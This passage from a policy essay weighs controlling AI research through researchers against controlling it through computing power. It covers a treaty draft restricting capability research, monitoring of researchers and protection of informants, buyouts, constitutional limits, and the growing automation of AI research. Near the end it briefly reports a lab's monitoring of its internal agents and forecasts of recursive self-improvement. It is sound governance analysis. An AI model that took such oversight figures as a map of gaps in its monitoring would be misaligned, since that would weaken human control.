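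Member governments may also be slow to agree. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026), the Commission was still seeking members for RAISE's academic advisory board nearly two years after RAISE originated in von der Leyen's 2024 programme. The Centre for Future Generations would limit political representatives to strategic decisions and leave daily management to the director. That should speed up hiring and chip purchases, though some delay could be useful before the release of a dangerous model.

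National interests are harder to manage. The think tank warns that members might steer money to their own industries. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits, and that goal would make it difficult for the laboratory to hold back a useful but risky system. Politics can also exclude good researchers. Switzerland is home to both CERN and Apertus, but a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo in 2025 that the European project was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*).

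The strongest safety case for a public frontier laboratory assumes that it would replace other developers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage compares AI development today to a world in which each building has only one builder, who lacks the time and skills to make it safe. He thinks a team could do better, though he isn't sure that combining efforts is the right overall plan. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that concentrating development would be safer if each additional developer brings large risks. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that opens alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek adds to those risks. To get the benefit Brundage describes, governments would have to persuade the existing labs to join the project or stop training frontier models.

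## Could states agree to limit or redirect what AI researchers work on?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects current methods of building AI to lead to catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that would make every lab stop training frontier models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

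The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also restricts research, because limits on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years developers could match a 10²⁴ model with 10²² calculations, too few to require approval or monitoring.

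### What the draft forbids

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on spreading training across unmonitored sites, improving AI chip manufacturing, and designing more efficient chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal unless it advances general abilities. A frontier lab could therefore keep selling access to its existing models, but most of its capability researchers would have to stop their current work.

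An international technical body would divide the restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and ban conducting, funding, publishing or teaching "prohibited" research. In an emergency the body's director could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved it.

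### Interviews, auditors and informants

Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, explain what is restricted and punish violations. The United States and China would also monitor each other's compliance and that of all other countries. Their officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI labs.

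Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The 5,000 is a rough guess. They added up the contributor lists of six developers, which came to 2,708, and allowed for companies such as Anthropic that publish no list. If one official could hold 200 interviews a year, 25 officials could interview all 5,000 people annually. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would take 350 officials.

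Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and the informant's relatives. Governments could not retaliate by prosecuting them, restricting their movement or having them dismissed, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. They could report anonymously, and member countries would offer them asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology. But asylum would be hard to reach from a country with exit controls, because a researcher who already needs approval to travel could hardly prove that a refusal was retaliation.

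Two other provisions weaken the checks. A researcher's home government may send an observer to her interview to prevent misconduct, but she is unlikely to reveal a secret state project in front of an official from that government. The Executive Council must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Each country's intelligence services would still monitor the other, and could treat a veto as grounds for suspicion.

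### Why people are hard to check

A large training run needs thousands of chips, but a researcher can work out a better training method with a whiteboard and a few ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large projects but concede that small ones would be harder to find. Their partial solution is a list of approved methods for all training above 10²² calculations. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a monitored run, they would have evidence that someone had done restricted research. This could expose an idea only once somebody used it in a monitored data centre.

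Interviews would also produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of the 5,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and interviewers catch nine of them but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. About 250 of the 259 suspects would be innocent. Researchers who saw colleagues wrongly suspected would have good reason to avoid any topic near the boundary.

A lot of safety research is close to what Article VIII restricts, and the article has no exemption for it, even though one purpose of the halt is to give safety researchers more time. Researchers who found a method that made models both safer and more capable could not use it in a run above 10²² calculations until the technical body approved it. An exemption would help, but capability researchers would then have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

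Permitted work can cross the boundary by accident. An engineer who teaches a model to read X-rays from fewer examples may find that her method works for every kind of model. The draft requires governments to provide a secure way to report such discoveries. People will probably use it only if reporting doesn't put them under investigation.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary to prevent superintelligence. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to forgo certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues answer the objection that monitoring could help authoritarian governments by arguing that a company that built a controllable superintelligence might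 give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument may justify some surveillance, but it does not protect a researcher whose government misuses what it learns about her.

Their point about law-abiding researchers matters more, because even a ban that some researchers ignored could gain a lot of time. If the ban slowed the improvement in methods from a factor of three a year to 1.3, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² calculations would take more than 17 years instead of four. A sudden breakthrough could still erase that gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and the paper that introduced it had only eight authors.

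The draft also depends on AI systems being unable to do much of the restricted research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was still true in August 2025. That assumption is less safe now because labs give more of their research to AI agents, which officials can't track through employment records.

### The Soviet weapons scientists

The draft's articles make no provision for researchers whose work would end, but its commentary acknowledges that some may lose their jobs and suggests offering incentives as well as threatening penalties. It cites the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the centre in 1992, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Russian state funding for science had collapsed, and Western governments feared that weapons experts would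 sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The centre paid these experts to do civilian research instead.

The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports about 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions since 1994, and over $860 million spent on about 2,760 projects. That is less than $12,000 per participant over the whole period.

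Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, tested whether such payments worked. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Among grant recipients, 12% said they would be willing to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those who had never applied or had been turned down, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's report of a lecture by Ball. In their article *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber judged the programmes a success overall but warned that a fifth of all respondents would still consider such a job.

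With about 300 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects at home, which could explain it. The survey's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants made no difference. Russian grants probably went to stronger scientists too, so this is some evidence against that explanation.

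The survey has other limits. It recorded what people said they would consider, not what they did. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear scientists who worried Western governments most. The State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey, which was meant to evaluate that programme. The survey also covered Western grants in general, so it can't isolate the centre's effect.

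The centre often paid for only part of a scientist's time. According to the National Academies, American government auditors noted in 1995 that recipients might spend the rest of their time working on weapons. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone any good the grants did. Grants for safety research at a frontier lab would have a similar weakness if the lab kept training more capable models.

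The number of people still willing to join a secret project matters as well as the percentage. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. If payments left 12% of 5,000 displaced AI researchers willing to join, the project's organisers would have 600 people to choose from. David Luan, who headed an Amazon research lab, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

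### Paying AI researchers to stop

Even without a treaty, governments or donors could also pay capability researchers to leave, but they would have to outbid the labs. Matching OpenAI's average stock award of about $1.5 million for all 5,000 researchers would cost $7.5 billion a year, not counting salaries. That is almost nine times the total the National Research Council counted for the ISTC, but less than 3% of private American investment in AI in 2025.

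*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that employees with shares stand to lose money if their company stops capability work, and suggests that companies buy the shares back. Some researchers might accept a guaranteed income even if it were worth less than their shares on paper. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

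Replacement is a bigger problem than cost. If the labs filled all 5,000 vacancies with people 80% as productive, the programme would remove the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, at $7.5 million each per year. Paying the replacements to leave would cost more and show students that they could get a buyout by joining a frontier lab. The payer could limit the offer to people already employed on a date before the announcement. That would work once, but a generous first round would lead people to expect another.

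Paying people to move into safety research looks better than paying them to stop. In Gan's model, safety work does ten times as much good as capability work does harm. On that assumption, if a researcher left capability work and her replacement was 80% as productive, her safety work would do five times as much good as her leaving, even if she was only a tenth as productive as in her old job. But she would have to do real safety research. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a forum proposal to offer top researchers large sums to work on alignment, drew the objection that a thousand people would find reasons to think they had solved the problem without understanding why it was hard. Paying for time instead of solutions would avoid arguments over who had solved it, though somebody would still have to judge the work.

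A payment programme would be easier to run alongside a ban, because frontier labs could no longer offer the same work and the labs' shares would probably be worth much less. Researchers might then find $300,000 a year attractive. Paying 5,000 people that much would cost $1.5 billion a year. The ISTC is a better precedent for this case, since the scientists it supported had also lost most of their funding.

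Payments without a ban also face a legal difficulty in California, where many frontier researchers work. State law voids most contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, so a researcher could probably take a lump sum and then return to a lab. A salary for a new full-time job would be safer, because the payer could stop paying if she left.

### Would the courts allow it?

A treaty can't override the American Constitution, so Congress would have to write research limits that the courts would accept. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research to prevent its publication would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would have to convince judges that a paper on training methods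 posed such a threat, even though experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The closest software case was brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s and objected to needing a government licence to share it. A district court treated his code as protected speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only machines read. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the case doesn't settle the question. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights. Company research may get less protection than university research.

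Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research. In the United States, restricting funding would be much easier than restricting publication, since the government can usually choose what its grants pay for. It could also restrict large training runs, which are closer to conduct than to speech. American courts usually uphold limits on an occupation if the limits have a rational purpose, so a ban on doing certain work is more likely to survive in court than a ban on writing about it. But researchers could then publish a dangerous method that they were forbidden to test, and someone outside the agreement could test it.

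European law protects research and work more explicitly but also allows limits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees freedom of scientific research and the right to choose an occupation. Governments may restrict both by law if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The European Convention on Human Rights allows similar limits on freedom of expression. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, yet a 1990 law makes it a crime to use human embryos for research. A European ban on clearly defined AI experiments could therefore hold up in court. A power to change what is banned without notice would be harder to defend, because people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids.

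## Are people a better or worse point of control than computing power?

Checking what researchers are working on is hard, which is one reason to control chips instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest case for governing AI through chips, based on four properties of the hardware.

- Chips are detectable. In 2024 a cluster of 20,000 leading Nvidia chips drew more than 25 megawatts, and a large data centre needed permits and up to several billion dollars.
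- They are excludable, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user.
- They are quantifiable, since anyone with access can count them and measure their speed.
- A few companies dominate the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The paper rates computing power "high" on all four tests. It rates talent "low" on quantifiability and "medium" on the rest.

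### The same tests for researchers

Researchers are easy to find while they publish, since anyone can download a list of NeurIPS authors. They are harder to find inside a secretive lab, and satellite images can't reveal what they are working on. This problem is milder for chips, but an inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what it is being used to train unless the owner reports it.

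Excluding people is harder than restricting access to computing power. A government can refuse a researcher a visa or a permit, but she keeps what she knows. She can resign and join a rival, or teach a method to 20 colleagues without losing it herself. Once somebody publishes the method, nobody can withdraw it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. People also have rights to privacy, free association and free thought, which the paper accepts as proper limits on governing talent.

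Skill is harder to measure than computing power because it has no standard unit. Two clusters with the same chips can do roughly the same amount of work, but two teams of 100 researchers may differ enormously in what they can do. Citation counts favour older researchers and some fields over others. However, computing power is a poor measure of safety research. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one July week went to safety, but cautioned that safety work can take a lot of time without much computing.

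Frontier researchers appear to be concentrated, with perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. But universities in many countries can train more of them, while the chipmaking machines that only ASML makes took decades to develop.

Chips therefore do better on all four tests, though their advantage shrinks as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. A fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models every year, and so far people have found most of the improvements in methods.

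Labs can also redeploy chips, much as they replace staff. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for the affected type of training fell by 59.2% the following week. Increased work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

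### Judgement, testimony and refusal

Engineers, unlike chips, can object to how they are used. When Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the American military, the company withdrew from it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes in a footnote that talent can be a means of governance even if it isn't the best target.

People can also explain what records leave unclear. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, during its study at Anthropic, learned from staff that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions. Records of chip use could have shown that agents were running, but not how much they had helped.

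Finally, someone has to decide what work is worth doing. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. Very little of what its AI agents write is high-level planning. All three advantages depend on people continuing to do or direct the work.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype index based on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a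 general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction, but none had reached level 5, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

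OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

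Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own development rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, and that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's November study estimated that the pace had about doubled. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

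METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's contribution.

Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought its newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

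Evidence from outside Anthropic is less dramatic. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of released models has risen at a constant 14 points a year since September 2024. METR tested whether six AI models could speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. The experiment took place in the spring, so newer models may do better.

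Even a real doubling need not feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed one:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

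On their calibration, this requires each extra point on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts the product at about 0.6, and it seems to be rising.

In the paper's equations, a product of 0.6 would still speed up progress, which would eventually settle at about 2.5 times the rate without feedback (1/(1 − 0.6)), as long as labs kept adding people and chips at a steady rate. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that can't yet sustain itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

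### If agents can replace researchers

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Suppose agents can do whatever a researcher does, and the earlier lab of 1,000 researchers has agents that do as much work as another 3,100 people. This is a generous estimate, because OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 counts the agents' running time. Losing a tenth of its researchers would cut the lab's total effort by 2.4%, while losing a tenth of its agents would cut it by 7.6%.

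The lab could make up for losing the 100 researchers by running 3.2% more agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year. If the lab's number of agents grew at that rate, it would make up the loss in about ten days.

Since AI agents could take over tasks that researchers refused, a licence would do little unless it also applied to computing. For example, it could forbid a data centre to start a large training run without a licensed engineer's approval. Visas and exit controls would also have less effect on where research happens, so it would matter less where Wei, the capability researcher in the earlier example, worked, and access to chips would matter more.

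Public bodies could also replace scarce staff with agents, if they could pay for them. OpenAI's median researcher uses over $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth use over $7,000. Giving AISI's 100 technical staff the median amount for 220 working days would cost about £10 million, or 15% of the institute's budget before the new funding. Giving them as much as the heaviest users would cost about £116 million, far more than the whole budget.

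### If agents need researchers to direct them

Now suppose that an agent is useless without somebody to choose its task and judge the result. Losing 100 of the 1,000 researchers then idles a tenth of the agents, and buying more chips doesn't help. If the constraint is instead the 50 senior people who decide which experiments to run, losing five of them has the same effect.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give one reason to expect this by comparing an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the higher ones to people. Checking can also be a constraint. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

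An Anthropic staff study from October 2026 supports both cases. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. People may have left some of those sessions open, but the figure fits the idea that human attention is scarce. The share of beginners among new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, which suggests agents are replacing junior staff. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the technical teams kept growing and that the study can't show AI caused the change.

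For now, agents probably substitute for junior staff and complement the people who direct the agents. Licensing those who direct agents would cover fewer people and make each refusal matter more. But the group is hard to define, because managers and other non-engineers at Anthropic increasingly write and deploy code. A law that licensed "AI engineers" could miss managers who use agents to do engineering work.

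The O-1 and similar visas for a few senior researchers would matter more than the size of the H-1B programme. Someone like Lin, just out of her doctorate, might struggle to find a job that made use of her visa. China's practice of listing individuals by importance would become more effective, and harder on the people listed.

Public employers would have to compete for the most expensive researchers. But they could recruit the beginners that labs now pass over and give them the practice they need to become good judges of research. Labs that stop hiring beginners may eventually run short of people who can direct AI agents.

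In either case, fewer people might see the work or be asked to do it, so fewer could testify about it or refuse. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to humans.

### Which measures can act in time?

| Measure | First effect | Larger effect |
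|---|---|---|
| Exit controls | Days | Years, as students decide where to build careers |
| Visa restrictions | Days to months | Years, because arrivals are few compared with residents |
| Secondments and embedded evaluators | Weeks to months | Years, if enough people stay on |
| Public testing institute | Months | About three years to reach AISI's present size |
| Registration or licensing | Over two years for California's auditors | A decade or more; Texas waited 15 years for its software exam |
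| More doctoral places | About a year, in admissions | A decade |

Limits on chips can take effect quickly too. If a lab's stock would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year, receiving no new chips would leave it with 30% of what it had expected by the end of that year.

Forecasts for automated research range from 2027 to the early 2030s, and they don't all predict the same thing. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher under human supervision by March 2028. The newsletter Natural20 reported earlier in 2026 that METR's forecasting model predicted 99% of AI research tasks would be automated in 2032. METR's November study found no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but METR has no confidence in that conclusion.

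A register approved in December 2026 that followed California's timetable would open in spring 2029, a year after OpenAI's target but about three years before 2032. A doctoral student who started in 2027 might graduate after both dates. If the early forecasts are right, only measures that use existing staff and institutions, such as placing more evaluators in labs or expanding AISI, can matter much. If the 2032 forecast is closer, governments have time to train people and write professional standards, but the standards should cover the work engineers delegate to agents as well as their own.
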